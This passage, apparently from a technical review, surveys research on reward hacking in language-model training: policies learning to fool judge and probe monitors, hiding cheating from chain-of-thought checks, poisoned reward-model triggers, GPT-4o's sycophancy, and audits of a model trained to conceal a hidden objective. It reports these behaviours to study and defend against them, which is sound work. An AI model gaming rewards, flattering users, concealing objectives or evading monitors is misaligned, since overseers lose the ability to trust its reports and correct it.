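All of this assumes that the strong check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on what the policy learns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a check that consistently misses some kinds of error would push the policy towards them. They measured hack rates with the same strong check that supplied the corrections, so a bad response that passed both checks would have counted as correct. That is probably rare with a full test suite, but it could be common if the strong check were a larger judge model.

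The experiments also began after hacking had appeared, and they lasted only 40 steps in two environments where strong checks were easy to perform. It is not yet known whether the hacks would return in a longer run, or whether the plan works when each check is an expert review that takes an hour and is sometimes wrong.

### Penalties from a monitor

If strong checks are too expensive, a developer can run a second model as a monitor that checks every response for cheating and reduces the reward when it finds any. The monitor then becomes part of the scorer, so the policy can learn to exploit the monitor's errors too.

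Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested two types of monitor with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and ten runs per setting. The main environment used programming problems that the policy could pass by interfering with the tests. One type of monitor was a judge model that read the response, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking with either type.

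#### Accuracy before training

The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked. Wong and colleagues compared them with artificial monitors that had access to the correct answers but gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These worked as well as or better than real monitors with equal or higher accuracy.

The rewards show why random errors do less harm. A passing response earns 3.5, a failing one 0.5, and the penalty is 3. If the artificial monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns on average

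3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, for an average reward of 1.55, which false alarms reduce to 1.25. Honesty still earns more reward than hacking, and since the monitor's errors are random, the policy can't find a kind of hack that the monitor misses more often. But a real monitor's errors follow patterns. If the policy finds a kind of hack that the monitor catches only 30% of the time, that hack earns an average of 2.6. In this example, hacking earns more than honesty when the monitor's catch rate for some kind of hack falls below 75%.

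Four judge models had similar accuracy on a test before training, but the more capable ones were generally more reliable during training. Policies trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems when the loophole was closed, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the weakest. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

#### Held-out judges failed too

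In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used as the monitor fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same responses to three judges not used in training, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The policy had learned to exploit weaknesses that all four judges shared, although they came from different companies. A developer who used one of the three as a held-out judge would have missed many of the same hacks. The intervals around these figures are wide, and stronger judges might have done better.

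Policies also learned to evade probes. At first, they wrote hacks that the probe already failed to detect. Later, their internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores than it would have given the original model for the same text, even though the only signal the policy received from the probe was a penalty. This change worries researchers because it could also make other tools that read the model's internals less reliable.

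#### How hard to penalise

Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. Stronger penalties stopped it more often but also encouraged evasion, and at the highest setting 40% of runs broke down, with the policy giving only wrong answers. When probes flagged the responses, discarding those responses instead of penalising them prevented the change in internal activity, but hacks that the probe misclassified still spread. Discarding didn't help when judges did the flagging.

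Easier problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. Among unmonitored runs, all hacked on the hard problems and 60% hacked on the easy ones. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a more sensitive monitor and a more capable judge in two other environments. In medical conversations, this reduced the rate of agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis by 23 percentage points, with no loss in performance. In biographies, it reduced the rate of hacking by inventing facts by 86 points, while a similarly improved probe reduced it by only 9. The experiments used one small model and loopholes known to the researchers, and no method removed all the hacking without affecting performance.

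### Signals kept out of the reward

Some information is more useful if it never affects the reward. One example is the reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many models write before they answer, in which they sometimes state an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, but warns that changes in training may make the reasoning less informative.

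A calculation shows how training on the reasoning could do that. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses cheat, and the reasoning admits it in 80% of those. Cheating earns three points more than an honest attempt, and β is 1. The KL-penalised optimum then multiplies the odds of cheating by e³, or about 20. Now suppose the developer subtracts three points whenever the reasoning admits to cheating.

| | Responses that cheat | Responses that admit it |
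|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 8% |
| After training, reasoning not in the reward | 69% | 55% |
| After training, admissions penalised | 35% | 5.8% |

The penalty halves cheating compared with training without it. But cheating still more than triples over the course of training, while the developer sees fewer admissions of it than before. If the reasoning had been left out of the reward, cheating would have risen to 55%, but the rise would have been obvious. The same happens with a judge or a probe, because the policy earns the same reward whether it behaves better or misbehaves in ways the penalty misses.

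According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. The guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Developers can follow both recommendations if graders base the penalty on the model's actions and answers.

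Developers can break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes some OpenAI training runs in which graders received the chain of thought. Redwood, an AI safety organisation outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences.

Hiding the reasoning may not protect it completely, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Wong and colleagues cite research in which penalties based only on the output also made the reasoning less revealing. A developer therefore has to keep checking whether the reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes doing this during training and before deployment.

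A check can also become less reliable even if it isn't used in the reward. If a team trains 20 policies and releases the one that its held-out judge scores highest, it has selected for that judge's errors as well as for quality, much as best-of-20 sampling does. The same happens if the team keeps changing the training recipe until the judge's score is high enough. In both cases, the chosen policy's score is probably too high, and the team needs another judge, or a strong check it hasn't yet used, to find out by how much.

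## Searching a scorer for errors on purpose

A held-out judge can reveal a scorer's errors only in the responses the judge receives, which usually come from a policy that has already trained against the scorer. Developers can also look for errors before training by generating inputs likely to mislead the scorer. This kind of adversarial audit can find new flaws, whereas measuring exposure, as Lyu and colleagues do, covers only flaws that someone has already listed. Some audits need only the scorer's output, while others need a second scorer, the preference data or access to the scorer's internal activity.

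### Altering prompts and responses

A typing error in a question shouldn't change which answer is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses changes like this to test how stable a reward model's preferences are. It measures the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred response, which it calls confidence. If a typing error cuts that response's lead from two points to one, confidence falls from 88% to 73%. An accuracy test would miss this drop because it would count both cases as correct, but the size of the lead matters a great deal in training with a KL penalty.

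The tester scores each pair of responses before and after the alteration and records how far the confidence drops. The average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops is the effect size. To see whether chance could explain it, the tester assumes that the alteration has no real effect, in which case each drop could as easily have been a rise of the same size. The tester then flips the signs of the drops at random, many times over, and counts how often the flipped data look at least as bad as the real data:

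p = (number of flips at least as bad + 1) / (number of flips + 1)

Suppose the confidence falls on all ten pairs in a small test. Only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of rises and falls has ten falls, so p is about 0.001. This calculation does not assume that the drops follow a bell curve.

If the alterations had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The framework therefore includes a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures.

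Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models with ten alterations. The table shows the number of models whose confidence fell significantly on chat prompts, based on the significance marks in the paper's results.

| Alteration | Applied to | Models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Responses | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Responses | 20 |
| A random web link | Prompt | 13 |
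| A random username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation with added detail and formatting | Responses | 11 |
| Added formatting and structure | Responses | 9 |
| Added length | Responses | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

According to the paper's text, 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of alteration. But the marks show that 22 models had at least one significant drop, and 15 had drops from both prompt and response alterations. By either count, most of the models failed on at least one kind of alteration.

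Zang and colleagues conclude that the models may depend more on surface wording than on meaning. That may be true, but some of the lost confidence could be justified. Translation also tests how much text in the target language the reward model was trained on, and swapping in synonyms can make a good answer slightly worse.

To test whether the audit predicts training results, they took five reward models that had done well on it and five that had done badly. They used each one to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of alteration as in the audit. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more the altered data worsened its policy's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is a strong result for ten models, though choosing them from the two extremes probably raised the correlation. It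 also shows only that sensitivity to these alterations carries over to training with them, not that the audit predicts reward hacking.

The test can miss even errors on its list because it measures the average drop. An alteration that weakens half the preferences and strengthens the other half by the same amount produces an average drop of zero.

### Training an adversary

Reinforcement learning can search for errors that nobody has thought to list. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy, the adversary, to write responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. Their method, Adv-RM, needs scores from both models but doesn't look inside either. If r₁ is the score from the model under audit and r₂ the score from the other, the adversary earns

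r₁ − λ × r₂

provided that r₁ is above a threshold. The threshold is the average score that the audited model gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. A response below the threshold earns much less, whatever the second model's score.

Bukharin and colleagues put both models' scores on a common scale and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10 and a threshold of zero, a response that scores 2 on the audited model and 1 on the second model earns 2 − 10 = −8, while one that scores 0.5 and −2 earns 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. The adversary therefore looks for responses that the second model scores very low and the audited model still scores above average. With equal weights, an excellent answer could also earn a high reward just because the two models scored it differently.

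The unequal weights and the threshold in the adversary's objective both matter. In a test with a larger reward model as the gold standard, 93% of the adversary's responses to training prompts scored above average with the audited model and in the bottom few percent with the gold model. That share was 16% with equal weights and zero without the threshold.

A filter then keeps only the responses that pass the threshold and have an r₁ − λr₂ value at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. About one in 40 ordinary responses would have a value that high if the values followed a bell curve.

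The search also worked on three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators compared the adversary's responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced which. They agreed that the reward model had given the higher score to a worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. An obvious alternative, training a policy against the reward model for three times as long as was useful, succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases. Many of the errors were crude, such as high scores for text containing nonsense. The errors also differed between models, and the two larger models did not overrate the same responses.

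#### Retraining on what the adversary finds

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each of the adversary's responses with an ordinary response that scored above average, and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and run the adversary again. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversary's responses are similar to one another.

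With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. In the experiment with a gold model, the best score a policy reached improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score did not fall much afterwards. The repaired model's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, against 83.3% for the ordinary one, so that benchmark barely reflected the difference. The whole process took three times as much compute as ordinary training.

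The labels are generated without human effort, so some are wrong. On the largest of the public reward models, annotators failed to confirm about a fifth of the adversary's successes. Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that the search misses any bad response that both reward models rate highly. In their experiment with a gold model, the two reward models had the same training data and differed only in their random seed, so they probably shared many errors.

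The same experiment helps explain why an ensemble's disagreement is a weak predictor of quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversary's. Disagreement seems informative only when it is unusually large, and ordinary responses seldom produce that much.

### Steering text towards a mistake

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the audited reward model to guide the search, so they don't need a second one. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write bad responses by reversing the labels in the preference data. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, the reward model scores the text with each one added, and the method keeps the token with the highest score after adjusting for fluency. The result should be a bad response with a high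 score. To find the opposite error, a good response that the reward model underrates, the method uses a policy trained on the original labels and steers it towards low scores.

Reward models learn to score complete responses, so their scores for half-finished text are only rough. The method also assumes that a policy trained to write bad responses keeps writing them while the reward model steers it. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check this assumption.

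They generated variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. A bad variant counts as a failure if the reward model scores it above the original good response, and a good variant counts as one if it scores below the original bad response. They then trained a new reward model on the original data plus the failures.

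| Preference dataset | Original pairs | Pairs with REFORM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

The paper describes the added data as 5%, but its counts show growth of 10%. Growth of 10% means two new pairs for each selected one, which is possible only if the filter discarded nothing, so the counts may be from before filtering. Even 10% is a small addition compared with RRM, which expanded the same datasets eightfold.

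The repaired reward models were slightly less accurate, but the drop was smaller than the sampling error of a test with 512 pairs. On average, they were more robust to padded, repetitive or misspelled responses, though not to changes in capitalisation. Policies trained with them were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful.

REFORM's clearest advantage was in finding good responses that score too low, which random changes and prompts to a general language model mostly failed to find. Those simpler methods did find bad responses that score too high, the more dangerous error in training, about as well as REFORM did. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every failure, and they point out that the method doesn't explain the failures it finds.

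### Reading the reward model's internal activity

A reward model condenses much internal activity into one number. Two responses with the same score can produce quite different activity, so an audit of that activity may distinguish deserved scores from those obtained by exploiting the model's errors.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The hacker is a policy rewarded for responses that the reward model scores highly and the auditor fails to flag. The auditor is a small network that takes the activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. When the hacker starts to evade the auditor, the auditor trains on the hacker's latest responses, mixed with earlier ones so that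 it can still detect older exploits.

#### Labelling suspicious examples

The auditor needs labelled examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred responses from the original preference data that also pass a separate check of quality for the task. The exploits come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good, so Beigi and colleagues rank them by suspicion:

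suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G, the excess score, is the amount by which the hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the hacker's 7, then G = (7 − 3) / 2 = 2.

C compares two directions in the reward model's internal activity, one from the rejected response to the preferred response and the other from the rejected response to the hacker's response. C is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. A response with G = 2 and C = 0.9 has a suspicion of 0.2, because it seems to have improved in the way people wanted. With C = 0.1, the suspicion is 1.8.

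The excess score, G, accounts for most of the full formula's improvement over guessing. An auditor trained with G alone rated a genuine response above an exploit 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the full formula and 50% for guessing.

#### Using the auditor in training

After this contest, the auditor's estimate scales the reward for an ordinary policy:

reward = score × (auditor's probability)^γ

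The reward model could not distinguish 500 genuine responses from 500 exploits. The auditor put the average probability of being genuine at 89% for the genuine responses and 21% for the exploits, while GPT-4, reading only the text, gave averages of 78% and 34%. With γ = 2, a response at 89% keeps 79% of its score, and one at 21% keeps only 4%. The formula needs positive scores, since it would raise a flagged response's score from −4 to nearly zero. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to rescale them first.

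Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking with three small language models. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 are typical.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length in tokens | Cheating on code tests | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
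| PPO, mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same hacker, so the difference in their results comes from how the developer uses the hacker's responses. The auditor reduced hacking more than retraining did, and the policy stayed almost as helpful as under plain PPO. But the policy still cheated on code nearly five times as often as before training.

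Wong and colleagues found that policies can evade a probe by changing their own internal activity. A policy can't do that here, because the auditor reads the activity of a reward model that doesn't change during training. But the policy can still find text that the auditor misjudges, and the auditor no longer learns at this stage.

An auditor also mainly recognises the kinds of exploit that its hacker found. An auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at spotting responses that were merely long, and vice versa, rating genuine responses above exploits 75% to 77% of the time. When either the training or the test involved cheating on code, the figure was only 55% to 62%. Beigi and colleagues add that the method may miss failures that lie in the same direction as real preferences, and failures caused by faults in the preference data.

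#### Editing the last layer

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a reward model's internal activity to repair it without retraining. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a response with a known flaw to a correct one. For each kind of flaw, they find the average difference in internal activity between the two responses, then remove the part of the last layer's weights that responds to those differences.

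One benchmark contains 1,203 pairs of a correct and a flawed response, many of them about law and compliance. Eight public reward models preferred the correct response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Editing the models to target particular kinds of flaw raised that rate on those kinds by 21.1 percentage points on average, 13.7 points more than fine-tuning did. According to the paper's text, results on other kinds of flaw also improved for all eight models, but the results table shows small declines for three. No policy was trained against an edited reward model, and the method can only remove errors for which the developer already has examples.

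Their results also cast doubt on Zang and colleagues' finding that reward models are much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. On the hard part of the benchmark that both groups used, seven of the eight unedited models ranked fewer than half of the code pairs correctly. The models may have seemed steadier because their preferences were weak or wrong to begin with, so their confidence had little room to fall.

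### Reading off what a scorer prefers

When responses are very short, a developer can test every possible one using only the reward model's scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

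The resulting rankings differed sharply, even between reward models from the same developer. The models tended to overrate common words, and they distinguished more finely among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones. Some gave very low scores to words for groups of people, including ethnic and religious minorities. Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, and a policy trained on the scores could inherit it. In later work, some of the same researchers traced such leanings partly to the base model.

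An ordinary test set would probably not contain these answers, so the scan finds things that accuracy figures miss. But it checks every possible answer only for one prompt and answers one token long. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are about 16 billion two-token answers, so the researchers used an optimisation method to look for longer answers with high or low scores. This method does not guarantee that every answer has been checked.

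He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, work with full responses and describe a reward model's preferences in words. A language model, the explainer, reads two responses and proposes specific behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. Another model then rewrites the responses to test each proposal. If a proposal is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. He and colleagues train the explainer with DPO to prefer proposals that pass both tests.

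For one public reward model, this training raised the share of proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. No other combination of reward model and explainer exceeded 48%, so more than half of the explanations failed the full test. The rewriting may have caused some of these failures, since it is hard to change one behaviour and leave everything else alone. The explanations are still useful as leads. He and colleagues used them to add suspected biases to rejected responses, and report that fine-tuning on the new pairs made reward models more robust on benchmarks of reward hacking.

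### Whether an audit would find a planted trigger

RewardExplainer looks for differences between two responses to the same prompt. If a trigger in the prompt caused the higher score, it would be present for both responses and so wouldn't show up as a difference. Most of these audits have a similar problem because they vary the responses but don't change the prompts.

An adversary like the one in Adv-RM will find only the reward model's ordinary errors if the prompts lack the trigger. The developer may repair them all and still be left with the planted one. Even scoring every possible response to those prompts would not reveal the planted error.

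A trigger is easier to find if it is a single word in the response, as in Tong and colleagues' most effective attack on judges. A developer could add each token of the vocabulary in turn to a bad answer and look for a jump in the grade, which takes about 128,000 gradings for one answer. Adv-RM might also find such a word, but only if its second reward model is uncompromised and the adversary happens to produce the word.

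#### Searching over prompts

To find a trigger in the prompt, a tester can take a safe and a harmful reply to the same request, keep both fixed, and search for additions to the prompt that make the reward model score the harmful reply above the safe one. The choice of request would matter little for a trigger like Rando and Tramèr's, which worked across many harmful topics. Zang and colleagues ran a small version of this search with random usernames and links.

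Random additions are unlikely to succeed, though. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take 66 years. A guided search needs feedback on whether it is getting closer, which it can't get if a trigger works only when complete. It could make progress if reward models respond partly to triggers that are nearly correct, as the policies that Fu and colleagues tested did.

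Finding an error would also not prove tampering. In Zang and colleagues' audit, a random link in the prompt weakened the preferences of 13 public reward models, and nobody is known to have planted that weakness. Some additions probably also reverse the ranking of a model nobody has tampered with. The developer would want to fix such an error anyway, but might then stop searching and miss a planted one.

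#### Prompts from the preference data

A developer who has the preference data doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the poisoned pairs contain it. If the developer runs Adv-RM on all the prompts in the data, the adversary will sometimes write harmful replies to prompts that contain the trigger. These replies could pass the filter, because a tampered reward model would score them highly and a clean second model would not. If both reward models were trained on the poisoned pairs, they would agree and the filter would discard the replies.

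An auditor that reads internal activity has the same difficulty. Beigi and colleagues' auditor takes its examples of genuine quality from the preference data, where a dishonest annotator has marked harmful replies as preferred. Unless the separate quality check catches those replies, the auditor learns to classify them as genuine. The direction from the rejected reply to the preferred one would also point towards harm on those prompts, so the formula would count a harmful reply as an improvement.

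#### The 2024 competition

The main experiments behind all of these audits use reward models whose errors nobody planted, so they don't measure how well the methods find a trigger. A 2024 competition that Rando and Tramèr helped organise at a conference on secure machine learning tested trigger search directly, but on policies rather than reward models. Contestants tried to recover the triggers from several chat models based on Llama 2, each poisoned through its preference data with a different trigger.

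Leading entries compared the models with one another. The models were otherwise very similar, so tokens whose internal representations differed unusually between them were good candidates for parts of a trigger. This left far fewer possibilities to search than guessing would have. The contestants also knew that every model had a trigger and what the trigger did, whereas a developer who has downloaded a single reward model knows neither and may have no similar model to compare it with.

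A developer who trains reward models in-house could create similar models by training each one from the same base on labels from a different group of annotators, as in an ensemble divided by contributor. The developer could then compare the models' internal representations, as the contestants did. If a dishonest annotator had corrupted one model, Adv-RM would have an uncorrupted model to compare it with.

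## Signs of a faulty reward in the trained model

An error that every audit of the scorer misses may still show in the trained model's outputs. Sometimes the trained model is all an investigator has, because many developers release a model but keep its reward models private. Tracing a learned behaviour back to the reward is easiest when the behaviour is obvious and the investigator has the training records.

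### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

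Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the combined reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training favours it.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

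The A/B test was a poor check on this error because OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among their measures. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. The expert testers were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent check.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI doesn't say in either account how heavily it weighted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or how much sycophancy rose, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

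### A habit that outlasted its reward

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

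That pointed to the training of the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI found one reward signal that scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers without them. Hahm and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to show that their reward model favoured the word "AI".

The habit had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5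 never launched with the Nerdy personality.

Fixing a faulty scorer may not be enough if the developer has already used what it helped produce to train another model. OpenAI was also fortunate that the symptom was mentions of goblins, which are easy to count. A slight tendency to give bad medical advice can't be found with a keyword search, so it could spread in the same way for much longer before anyone noticed.

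Developers who know that a reward is exploitable can try to limit what a model learns from it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction justifying the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The model should then associate the behaviour with that instruction and not with ordinary requests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both exploited a known loophole in nearly 100% of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction.

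*Countdown-Code* takes this as evidence that the models had not deeply internalised the behaviour. It also means the models misbehave under one condition and look normal otherwise, like a model with a planted trigger. If a user's prompt happened to resemble the instruction, the behaviour might return.

### A model trained to please reward models

The flattery and the goblins were easy to see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a harder case at Anthropic to test whether auditors could uncover an objective that a model had learned to conceal.

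Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate or penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote documents presenting these errors as established facts, many of them citing a nonexistent Oxford study, and the researchers further trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on those documents. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and kept the other five out of this training. In one of the 47, reward models supposedly gave a heavy penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, so the training also taught the model to keep quiet about such effects. The researchers strengthened this concealment by training the model to withstand probing questions.

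There is fairly good evidence that the model learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, rather than just 47 separate habits. It began to exploit the five held-out errors, which appeared in the training documents but never earned a reward. It also sometimes exploited a newly invented error described only in a news article in its prompt. It acted on such articles more often when they described the biases of reward models than when they described those of, say, mathematicians. Models that weren't trained on the documents showed much less of this behaviour.

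#### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model, knowing nothing about its objective. They had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the held-out behaviours, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to name the cause and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Total hours of work |
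|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features and planted reply openings | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no feature analysis | Planted reply openings, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | Nothing | At least 70 |

The hours measure how long each team took to find the invented documents, after which the rest was easy. About 450 of the 4.5 million sequences in the sample of pretraining data discussed the errors. Someone who read 1,000 sequences at random would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one, so the teams needed a clue about what to look for.

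Teams 1 and 2 relied on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which responds to a particular kind of text. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI system with worrying behaviours and checked which features became active. Within 90 minutes, this led the team to a feature that responded to the invented documents.

Team 3 wrote the opening words of a reply, had the model continue them, and collected hundreds of samples. Some samples mentioned reward models or the Oxford study, which gave the team search terms. The team reached the documents slightly sooner through a made-up name that recurred in them, but that name was a quirk of the experiment, and a real audit couldn't count on having one.

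Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked for it by name, but the team never learned the name. Without the training data, the team also couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly.

Marks and colleagues later found an easier way to get Team 1's result, without using the audited model at all. They searched the training data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match. Team 1's speed is therefore weaker evidence for reading a model's internal activity than it seems. Searching with the model's internal features did work better when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, where searches by meaning usually failed. The researchers already knew the answer when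 they ran these comparisons, and four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods.

### Tests on an open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using DPO in place of reinforcement learning, and released the resulting model. It was harder to interrogate than the original. After it was trained against probing questions, automated interviews almost never produced a confession, even when the interviewer was given the invented errors.

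Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal its knowledge in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a text about "the assistant". Both methods essentially failed on the replication. Sheshadri and colleagues did use a sparse autoencoder built for the ordinary Llama to find an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the errors. They ran no blind audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor find the objective.

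#### Split Personality Training

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a second persona into a model to review the model's answers. This reviewer is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so training it can't change the answers that users see. The auditor then switches it on, and it writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

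Dietz and colleagues tested this on the open replication, with equal numbers of clean responses and responses that exploited an invented error.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter trained on the audited model's responses | 96.3% | 95.6% |

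The training data for the adapter in the last row left out every topic related to reward hacking, so the adapter had learned something more general than how to spot that one problem. Its reviews often named the invented error, and sometimes the Oxford study. But the researchers trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of two to four ways of asking for the review.

The ordinary Llama had no information about these errors but still flagged almost half of the affected responses, with few false alarms. The paper argues that outsiders can't detect the errors from the text because they are fictional, but an irrelevant atomic number in the middle of an answer looks odd to anyone. In a separate test with smaller models, Dietz and colleagues estimated that surface cues and the model's own knowledge contributed about equally to one measured effect, though they call the split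 approximate.

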